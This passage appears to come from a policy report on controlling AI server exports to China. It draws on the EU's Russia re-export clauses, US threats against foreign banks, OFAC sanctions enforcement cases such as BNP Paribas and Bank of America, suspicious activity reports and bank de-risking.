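According to Clifford Chance's *Guidance published on no re-export to Russia clauses* (2024), new contracts signed since March 2024 must include a clause prohibiting re-export to Russia, and most older contracts have needed one since December 2024. Sales to nine countries with similar controls, including the United States and Japan, are exempt. An exporter that learns a buyer has breached the clause must tell the authorities. The law firm Pinsent Masons explains that the clause must include a reasonably strong remedy, such as ending the contract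 and charging a penalty.

Suppose a German company sells components to a Turkish distributor, which resells them to a trader that ships them to Russia. Unlike an ordinary end-user certificate, the clause lets the German company punish the distributor without waiting for a government to act. But it doesn't bind the trader, which never signed the contract. The German company would have to require the distributor to get the same promise from its own customers, and a shell company would probably sign it and have no money to pay the penalty.

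The exporter also has a reason not to enforce the clause, since enforcing it would mean suing a customer. The duty to report a breach helps only if the exporter finds out about the breach.

Since June 2024, EU companies have also had to use their "best efforts" to ensure that foreign businesses they own or control do not undermine the sanctions, according to National Law Review's *Article 8a best efforts explained*. Without this duty, a European company could have left sales to Russia to a subsidiary in Dubai. Hughes Hubbard's *European Commission Releases FAQs on the “Best Effort” Obligation under EU Sanctions* explains that a parent can be liable if it knows what the subsidiary is doing and lets it continue. A parent that claims it did not know must show that it made appropriate checks. The Commission published further guidance in August 2025, according to Baker McKenzie's *EU Commission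 issues new guidance on best efforts obligations*.

Neither duty applies to an independent distributor's other sales, and an exporter may still avoid liability if it didn't know enough. B4Ukraine's *EU Technology Trade Sanctions on Russia* describes European exporters whose Russian customers were publicly known to buy for the military. Legal reviews suggested that in many of these cases the exporters could have avoided EU duties that depended on what they knew. B4Ukraine wants the EU to lower the knowledge threshold. BIS already has an easier case to prove because the American definition of knowledge is broader.

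It is hard to tell whether the EU's measures have reduced sales to Russia. The main studies of Russian customs records stop in December 2023, before exporters had to use the clause. Imports reported since then remain below their pre-war level, but they had already fallen by then, and several other measures took effect at about the same time as the clause. Nobody seems to have published an estimate of the clause's own effect. Covington's *EU adopts additional sanctions against Russia and Belarus and UK adopts sanctions* (2026) reports that the EU is still adding types of advanced technology to its restricted list, and that the UK has introduced end-use controls.

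### The threat to foreign banks

In December 2023 President Biden signed an order that let the Treasury sanction foreign banks for handling payments for Russia's arms industry. A bank in Mumbai or Almaty could lose access to the American financial system because of a customer's sale to Russia, even if local law allowed it.

India offers the clearest sign of an effect. In 2023 it sold Russia about $1 million to $10 million a month of one group of high-priority goods, which includes electronic components and navigation equipment. According to Risinger and colleagues, monthly sales rose to $69 million in June 2024 and $137 million in August. In July a senior Treasury official had reportedly warned India's banking association about payments for such goods. By September sales had fallen to $7 million, about 95 per cent below the August peak.

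A delay of a month or two between the warning and the fall is plausible, since goods already on order would still have shipped. But one country's sudden rise and fall is weak evidence, and a few large orders could produce much the same pattern. Risinger and colleagues also report similar warnings, and changes in behaviour, in Central Asia.

The effect on trade with China is much harder to see. Risinger and Hilgenstock found no immediate jump after the order in the premium that Russia paid China. Prices are an imperfect test, because a bank that refuses a payment may prevent a sale without changing the price of other sales. Still, if the order had made trade with China much riskier for every seller, prices would probably have risen.

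Banks seem to have limited rerouting somewhat even before the order. In the study of goods lost in transit, rerouting was less common for products that usually depend on trade finance, such as a bank's promise to pay the seller once the goods have shipped. A bank that provides this financing risks its own money, so it has a reason to read the shipping papers.

### How far this applies to AI servers

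AI servers should be easier to control than most chips that reach Russia. Export Compliance Daily's *US, Allies Should Crack Down on Chinese Chip Suppliers to Russia* (2024) cites an estimate that a suitcase can hold hundreds of semiconductors. The same cheap chip may go into a car or a missile, so its maker can't judge a buyer's purpose from the order. An AI server is heavy and needs a data centre with enough power and cooling. An order for 100 of them from an unknown trader is already unusual.

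There are also fewer transactions to watch. Russia's imports of battlefield goods in the first ten months of 2023 involved more than 800,000 of them, so the average value was

$8.8 billion ÷ 800,000 = $11,000

At the earlier assumed price of $300,000 each, the same money would have bought about 29,000 AI servers. BIS could keep a register of their serial numbers on an ordinary computer, but it could hardly track hundreds of thousands of small sales of unnumbered parts.

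The high price of AI servers also makes each shipment more tempting. On a typical $11,000 sale to Russia, a trader who has doubled the price of the goods makes $5,500 before expenses. A smuggler who adds only 10 per cent to the price of 100 AI servers makes $3 million, enough to pay for false leases, replica servers and bribes that would not be worthwhile for a box of ordinary chips. Smuggling AI chips in 2024 could therefore have been profitable despite the low premium.

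Restricted AI chips are harder to replace than many of the goods Russia lost. When European machine tools became unavailable, Russia could buy Chinese ones, though it paid about four times as much as China's other customers. China makes its own AI chips, but its developers have tried hard to get Nvidia's. The closest parallel in Russia's case is processors. China could not replace them, and Russia seems to have bought them through Hong Kong in smaller quantities. This suggests that good controls on AI servers could reduce China's supply for longer than most controls on Russia did, until Chinese chip makers catch up.

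The transit countries also differ. Much of Russia's supply came from or through China, which opposes the sanctions and is too large for the United States to isolate. Many diverted AI servers have reportedly passed through Southeast Asia and Taiwan, where governments have more reason to cooperate. Singapore and Taiwan joined the controls on Russia and have brought their own cases over AI servers. But the servers still end up in China, and pressure on one transit country can shift the trade to another. European goods were reaching Russia by new routes within a few months, whereas BIS has usually taken years to penalise a company.

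Support and repairs give Nvidia and the server makers a chance to notice a diverted server, which makers of simple chips rarely get. But they may not act on it. The four chip makers also had sales records and audit rights that could have revealed diversion, and mostly did not use them until officials or senators asked. A server maker could likewise record every support call from China and never compare the serial numbers with its sales records.

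Investigators also have better physical evidence from Ukraine than from China. They can take a chip out of a crashed missile, photograph its markings and ask the manufacturer about it. A serial number is a better lead than the markings on an ordinary chip, but nobody outside China can normally open a server in a Chinese data centre to read one.

Customs records could supply some of the missing leads. Officials could compare the servers that Taiwan reports sending to Malaysia with those that Malaysia reports receiving, as Chupilkin and colleagues did for Armenia and its neighbours. The international six-digit customs codes group AI servers with ordinary computers, so the published figures are too coarse for this comparison, and the two governments would have to share records of individual shipments. The comparison would still miss a server that Malaysian customs recorded correctly but a smuggler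 later sent on to China under a false description.

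## What penalties and reporting duties did in financial sanctions

Banks have worked under strict liability, reporting duties and compulsory compliance programmes for decades, so they offer the longest record of what the three do together. The US Treasury's Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC) enforces American sanctions, which bar banks from handling money for listed people, companies and governments. As under export controls, a bank can owe a civil fine even if none of its staff knew a payment was forbidden. Banks have responded by screening payments and reporting millions of suspicions a year, though it is less clear how much of this the fines caused. Some banks have also dropped customers who had done nothing wrong.

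### How the Treasury enforces sanctions

A bank compares the names on its accounts and payments with OFAC's list. If it finds a match, it generally has to freeze the money or reject the payment, and report this to OFAC within ten business days. OFAC therefore has a record of what banks stopped. BIS has no similar record for AI servers, since a seller that refuses a suspicious order usually doesn't have to report it.

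OFAC can respond to a violation with a warning letter or a civil penalty, and it can refer possible crimes to the Justice Department. Its penalty guidelines, which are much like BIS's, set a starting penalty at least 50 per cent lower for a company that reported its own violation. OFAC moved its penalty procedures to a new part of its regulations in September 2026, but according to Baker McKenzie (2026) the new rules record its existing practice.

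A bank can break sanctions rules without anyone intending to. In October 2026 Bank of America agreed to pay OFAC $11.66 million over 475 payments worth $14.8 million. Mr. Sanctions' *October 13, 2026* (2026) traces some of them to software that chose the intermediary banks for each payment using an outside vendor's directory, which included banks that OFAC had blocked after Russia invaded Ukraine. The payments averaged about $31,000, a tenth of the assumed price of one AI server. A large bank has to find such payments among millions of others, but a server maker could have an employee read every order.

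OFAC has also penalised people who relied on bad legal advice. Sidley's *Five Key Takeaways From 2025 U.S. Sanctions Enforcement* describes a lawyer who provided services to a trust linked to a sanctioned Russian. Counsel had advised that dealing with the trust was allowed, but the Russian still controlled it through a relative. The lawyer paid $1,092,000. The same problem could arise under BIS's suspended rule on half-owned companies, because a seller that only adds up shareholdings will miss a relative who acts on the real owner's instructions.

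### From many small cases to a few large ones

OFAC used to bring many more cases. *Going Fishing versus Hunting Whales* (Early and Preble, 2020) studies its enforcement from 2003 to 2018 and finds two strategies. Under President George W. Bush, OFAC "fished" for many violators and fined them small amounts. Under President Obama, it hunted "whales", bringing fewer cases with much larger fines. Congress had made those fines possible in 2007 by raising the maximum civil penalty from $50,000 per violation to $250,000 or twice the value of the transaction.

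According to CNAS (2019), the Center for a New American Security, OFAC took 153 actions against companies in 2003 and only seven in 2018, while the average penalty rose from $22,858 to about $8.2 million. The totals were therefore roughly

153 × $22,858 ≈ $3.5 million in 2003

7 × $8.2 million ≈ $58 million in 2018

OFAC imposed 16 times as much in penalties with less than a twentieth of the cases. Early and Preble put the average fine under Obama at $139 million for a foreign company and about $2.3 million for an American one. Part of the gap may reflect worse violations by foreign companies, since several large European banks had hidden sanctioned customers for years.

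#### BNP Paribas

The largest of these cases was against BNP Paribas, a French bank that admitted moving more than $8.8 billion through the American financial system for sanctioned parties in Sudan, Iran and Cuba between 2004 and 2012. The U.S. Department of Justice's *BNP Paribas Agrees to Plead Guilty and to Pay $8.9 Billion* explains how the bank hid these transactions. It used "satellite banks" in other countries as intermediaries between the Sudanese banks and New York, much as resellers allegedly stood between server makers and Chinese buyers. After some Cuban payments were blocked in the United States in 2006, BNP removed the references to Cuba and resent the money as a lump sum.

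In August 2005 a senior compliance officer at BNP warned colleagues that nine Arab banks were using their accounts only to clear dollars for Sudanese banks, and that this circumvented the embargo, but the business continued. Like the compliance team at Super Micro, BNP's compliance staff could identify the problem but lacked the power to end it.

In 2014 BNP pleaded guilty and agreed to pay $8.97 billion, slightly more than the value of the payments. That ratio is lower than the one for Applied Materials, which paid twice its sales, but a bank earns much less on a dollar that passes through it than a manufacturer earns on a dollar of sales. If BNP earned 1 per cent in fees, it broke even at a detection rate of

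1% ÷ 102% ≈ 1 per cent

The server maker in the earlier example broke even at 5 per cent. A penalty based on the transaction's value therefore threatens a bank more than it does a seller of expensive hardware.

New York's banking regulator also made BNP remove 13 employees, including the group's chief operating officer, and suspended dollar clearing for a year in the business lines most involved. Dollar clearing is the settling of dollar payments through American banks, and an international bank can hardly operate without it. The suspension was narrower than the ban on ZTE, so the authorities could impose it without closing the bank. BIS might find it easier to sustain a similarly narrow ban against a server maker, such as a ban on sales through distributors in one region.

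Manhattan's district attorney said that the seven big bank cases since 2009 had brought "a fundamental change in the way all banks conduct their business". BNP's own conduct casts some doubt on this, because its Iranian business continued into 2012, three years after the first of those cases and nearly two years after the bank had started its own investigation and promised to cooperate.

#### Since 2018

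OFAC still brings few cases. Sidley counts 17 in 2023, 12 in 2024 and 14 in 2025. Penalties came to more than $265 million in 2025, but 81 per cent of that was a single $215 million penalty on GVA Capital, a venture capital firm in San Francisco. BIS's civil penalties were similarly concentrated that year, with Cadence accounting for 88 per cent. GVA received the maximum penalty, and a venture capital firm may not have that much money of its own, so the Treasury may collect less than the total.

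Chambers' *Sanctions 2026* (2026) describes sanctions as an exception to a general decline in regulatory enforcement during President Trump's second term.

### Whether the penalties changed behaviour

The most direct statistical evidence comes from Early and Peterson's *The Enforcement of U.S. Economic Sanctions and Global De-risking Behavior* (2024), which studied trade between third countries and states under American sanctions from 2003 to 2015. This trade fell significantly as US penalties became more frequent and severe, even when the penalised company had no connection with either country. For example, a fine on a French bank might lead an Indian company to sell less to Iran.

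If that is right, companies learn from penalties on others, as a government with few investigators would hope. But the United States may impose large penalties while also tightening sanctions and pressing foreign governments to cooperate. While OFAC was fining European banks over Iran, for example, the United States and its allies were also adding sanctions on Iran. Researchers can adjust for published sanctions, but what officials tell foreign banks in private is harder to adjust for.

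Penalties also often come years after the violations, which makes their effect harder to measure. BNP's violations began ten years before its plea. Nasdaq, the stock exchange company, paid a penalty in December 2023 for transfers to Iran that an Armenian subsidiary had made between 2008 and 2014. A company will often stop when investigators first contact it, which may be years before the case becomes public. A study that compares each year's penalties with that year's trade can therefore miss the effect or find it in the wrong year.

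OFAC's figures also leave out much of what companies pay, so a study that counted only OFAC's penalties would understate the total. OFAC's share of BNP's penalty was $963 million, about 11 per cent, and BNP satisfied that share through its payments to the Justice Department.

#### Share prices

Berkowitz, Lezama and Nackley (2026), in *Sanctions, reputational losses and salience*, avoid some of the timing problem by studying share prices around the day of the announcement. OFAC normally keeps an investigation confidential until it has finished, and they found no warning of the penalties in the companies' earlier filings. For each company, they used the previous year's share prices to predict how its shares would normally move with the market, and then calculated

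unexpected return = actual return − predicted return

If a company lost more value than the penalty itself, they counted the difference as damage to its reputation.

Across 74 announcements about financial companies, they found no such damage. They then divided the cases by how often Americans had searched for "OFAC" on Google in the month before. They still found no damage when searches were low, but when searches were high, companies with larger penalties lost an additional 1.9 times the penalty from two trading days before the announcement to two days after, and 6.2 times from nine days before to nine days after.

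This is weak support for the idea that bad publicity multiplies the effect of a small fine. The result appears only after the sample is divided, and it rests on 22 announcements. The penalties also averaged only 0.002 per cent of a company's market value. For a bank worth $100 billion, that is $2 million, and 6.2 times that is about $12 million. An ordinary 1 per cent move in the bank's share price would change its market value by $1 billion, so minor unrelated news could easily outweigh the effect.

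OFAC seems to punish well-known companies more heavily. Olson (2026), in *How the U.S. Secures Broad Compliance with Little Action*, summarises research by Preble and Early on 207 companies. The best-known American companies paid about six times as much as obscure ones, and the best-known foreign companies about 18 times as much. A $4.1 million penalty on Berkshire Hathaway, Warren Buffett's investment company, attracted more than 100 news reports, while a $5.9 million penalty on the little-known Generali Global Assistance attracted seven. Preble and Early think that executives remember widely reported cases and overestimate their own risk, but Olson notes that they did not test whether other companies changed their behaviour.

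#### Spending on compliance

Berkowitz and colleagues also cite an estimate that American financial companies spent almost $46 billion in 2022 on complying with sanctions and money-laundering rules. They calculate that this is $11.1 million per company, compared with an average OFAC penalty of $3.3 million on financial companies, and infer that companies fear other consequences besides the fine.

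The comparison actually understates their point, because it sets the spending of every bank against the average penalty on the ten financial companies that received one. Those penalties came to about $33 million in total, so

$46 billion ÷ $33 million ≈ 1,400

The industry spent about 1,400 times as much on compliance as it paid OFAC that year. Even if only a tenth of that spending was for sanctions, the ratio would be 140 to 1. OFAC's usual fines cannot explain spending this much. Banks probably worry more about a rare penalty like BNP's, prosecutors, and supervisors who can restrict their business.

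#### Companies that report themselves

Self-reporting is another sign of whether companies fear detection. *The Past, Present, and Future of U.S. Sanctions Enforcement* (Early and Preble, 2021) found that 32 per cent of OFAC's cases under Obama involved voluntary disclosure, and 67 per cent during Trump's first term. The paper suggests that companies may have become more afraid of being caught, or that OFAC may have lost so many experienced staff that it found fewer violations itself.

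Their figures fit both. OFAC took 62 actions in Trump's first term, 20 per cent fewer than in Obama's second term. If the 32 per cent also held for Obama's second term alone, the numbers were roughly as follows.

| | Obama's second term | Trump's first term |
|---|---|---|
| Companies reported themselves | 25 | 42 |
| OFAC found out another way | 53 | 20 |
| Total | 78 | 62 |

Self-reported cases rose by about two-thirds, which suggests that the discount and the fear of a larger fine had some effect. Cases from other sources fell by more than half. That could eventually reverse the rise in self-reporting, since companies have less reason to report their own violations if they think OFAC has stopped looking for them.

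Early and Preble also argue that the penalty system works better against banks than against other companies. A bank can make thousands of forbidden payments, and each one adds to the maximum fine, whereas Berkshire Hathaway's case involved only 144 violations. They want Congress to base penalties partly on the violator's industry. That change is less necessary for AI servers than for most goods, because a single order can be large enough to expose the seller to a heavy fine.

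### Suspicious activity reports

Banks must also report customers they only suspect of a crime. Under the Bank Secrecy Act, a bank generally has 30 days after detecting signs of crime to file a suspicious activity report with the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), another part of the Treasury. The report is confidential, and the bank may not tell the customer about it. Banks and other financial companies filed about 4.6 million of these reports in fiscal year 2023.

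Banks complain that officials ignore most of their reports. In a 2018 survey by the Bank Policy Institute, which represents large banks, the median bank said law enforcement had followed up on about 4 per cent of its reports. But the Government Accountability Office, which surveyed six federal agencies, found in 2020 that more than 72 per cent of their investigators had used reports filed under the Bank Secrecy Act, including those on large cash payments.

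Both figures can be true, because most investigators could use some reports even though most reports went unread. The 4 per cent is also a poor measure of usefulness, since an investigator can find an address or a business partner in FinCEN's database without contacting the bank, and a report that nobody needed in 2023 may help identify a suspect in 2026.

The economic model of over-reporting predicts that banks will file too many reports when they face large fines for failing to report and none for reporting too much. Banks do face such one-sided penalties. In October 2026 FinCEN imposed a $1.2 billion penalty on Bank of America, while no bank has paid anything comparable for filing a useless report. The penalty was part of a package that the U.S. Department of the Treasury's *U.S. Treasury Announces Record Enforcement Actions Against Bank of America* calls the third-largest penalty in its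 history. The bank admitted wilfully violating the Bank Secrecy Act. According to *Treasury Penalizes Bank of America More Than $1.21 Billion* (2026), it had failed to report more than $5 billion in suspicious transactions on time, including some linked to Chinese money-laundering networks.

The large number of reports is consistent with the model, but it does not show that fines made the reports worse. That would require evidence that investigators learned less as fines rose, which the surveys cannot provide because each covers a single period. The Italian study of bank inspections found that the additional reports were not just low-quality ones, which is evidence against the claim.

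The Treasury has tried to reduce the number of weak reports. In October 2025 FinCEN and the bank supervisors told banks that they need not file a report merely because a cash payment was close to the $10,000 threshold for reporting cash, or write down their reasons every time they decided not to file. The penalty on Bank of America a year later gives banks a reason to file more. A compliance officer who reads about a $1.2 billion penalty may decide to file everything, even though FinCEN could fairly say that the bank had missed serious suspicions, not trivial ones. Bank of America must also search its old records for suspicious transactions it missed, which will produce more reports, some about money that moved years ago.

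Bank reports can also help enforce export controls. In 2022 BIS and FinCEN issued their first joint alert, on evasion of the Russia controls, and gave banks a code to put on related reports. Officials can use such a code to find the few relevant reports among millions, which removes part of the problem the model describes. A code for AI chips could have helped in the Tampa case, in which Chinese companies allegedly wired money to a supposed estate agent.

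### Customers who lost their banks

A bank that is unsure about a customer can investigate or close the account. Banks call the second option "de-risking". *Keeping Sanctions "Smart"* (2023) treats de-risking as a dilemma for the Treasury, because the fear that makes banks obey sanctions also leads them to refuse lawful business.

De-risking is rational when a customer brings in little money. Suppose a bank earns $20,000 a year from a small money-transfer company. If the company turned out to serve a sanctioned group, the bank would face a 50 per cent chance of a $50 million penalty. The bank loses money on such customers if the share of them that serves sanctioned groups is more than

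$20,000 ÷ (50% × $50 million) = 0.08 per cent

That is one in 1,250, whereas the server maker in the earlier example could tolerate up to one diverted order in 10. The server maker's maximum fine depended on the size of the order, but a bank can face a very large penalty over an account that earned it almost nothing. Banks are therefore likely to drop more lawful customers than server makers would under similar rules.

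The number of active correspondent banks, which hold accounts for foreign banks and make payments for them, fell by about a fifth between 2011 and 2018, according to researchers at the Bank for International Settlements. The remaining banks handled a growing value of payments, but a small country may have only a few correspondents, and its importers and migrant families pay more if one leaves. Banks left partly because of sanctions, but also because of money-laundering rules and low profits.

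Afghanistan is a more painful example. After the Taliban took power in August 2021, foreign banks abruptly stopped handling much of the country's business, although OFAC said Afghanistan was not under comprehensive sanctions. Food shortages worsened within weeks, and the country came close to famine. Most foreign aid stopped and the central bank lost access to its reserves at about the same time, so the banks were only part of the cause.

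The reply to this criticism is that the United States often wants banks to withdraw. In the mid-2000s Stuart Levey, a senior Treasury official, personally urged foreign banks to stop dealing with Iran, warning that it could hurt their reputations. Early and Peterson treat falling third-country trade as evidence of over-compliance and say that enforcement magnifies the harm to the sanctioned economy, but an official who wanted to isolate Iran could describe the same fall as success.

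That reply is convincing when a bank drops an Iranian arms company, but not when it cuts off food importers whom the Treasury has explicitly allowed banks to serve. *Keeping Sanctions "Smart"* discusses several remedies, including humanitarian exceptions and "comfort letters", in which officials assure a bank that it can safely handle a particular kind of transaction. A letter from BIS could similarly reassure a seller that was nervous about supplying a Malaysian university. It would help only if it came quickly, because a seller with other buyers waiting will not hold two servers for six months.

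### What a server maker has in common with a bank

Like a bank, a large server maker has many repeat customers and keeps central records that can show when a customer starts behaving differently. A distributor that usually buys 20 servers a month and suddenly orders 1,000 should be as noticeable as a small shop that deposits $1 million in cash. The important differences are what happens after the transaction and who is watching.

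| | Large bank | AI server maker |
|---|---|---|
| After a transaction | Sees the customer's later payments and can freeze the account | Usually sees nothing unless the customer asks for support or runs tracking software |
| Doubts about a customer | Must report them and has legal protection when it does | Has no general duty to report |
| Compliance programme | Required by law | Mostly voluntary, but can reduce a penalty |
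| Supervision | Officials examine it regularly | BIS usually investigates after a suspicion arises |
| Most serious loss | Its banking licence or access to dollar payments | Its export privileges |

Because banks must have a compliance programme, officials can punish them for poor checks without tracing each payment to a criminal. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, imposed a $750 million penalty on Bank of America for its deficient programme. TRACE International's *A Treasury Enforcement Action Echoes the Administration’s Anti-Corruption Priorities* explains that FinCEN credited this amount towards its own $1.2 billion penalty. OFAC's settlement over the forbidden payments was less than 1 per cent of the total. BIS, by contrast, generally has to prove an export violation first, which is difficult when the servers are in a Chinese data centre.

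The comptroller also keeps examiners at the largest banks year-round. They can read internal audits, question compliance staff and order changes before a violation is discovered. An examiner at Super Micro in 2025 could have asked why the compliance team had put holds on a customer and why those holds were repeatedly removed. A few large companies make most AI servers, so BIS would not need many examiners, but Congress would have to give it the authority to supervise those companies.

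A bank examiner can also rely on the threat of losing a licence, because a bank cannot operate without one. Companies need no such licence to assemble servers. The closest BIS could come would be to let only approved companies export AI servers and withdraw approval from those with poor checks. This would work better for large server makers than for resellers, because a reseller that lost its approval could buy through another company, just as the sanctioned Sudanese banks reached New York through satellite banks.

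Server makers could more easily adopt the banks' rules on sharing information. American law protects a bank from customer lawsuits over filing a suspicious activity report. It also lets banks that register with the Treasury share suspicions about money laundering and terrorism with one another. With similar protection, the server maker that put a hold on Megaspeed could have warned Nvidia and BIS without worrying that Megaspeed would sue if the doubts proved wrong.
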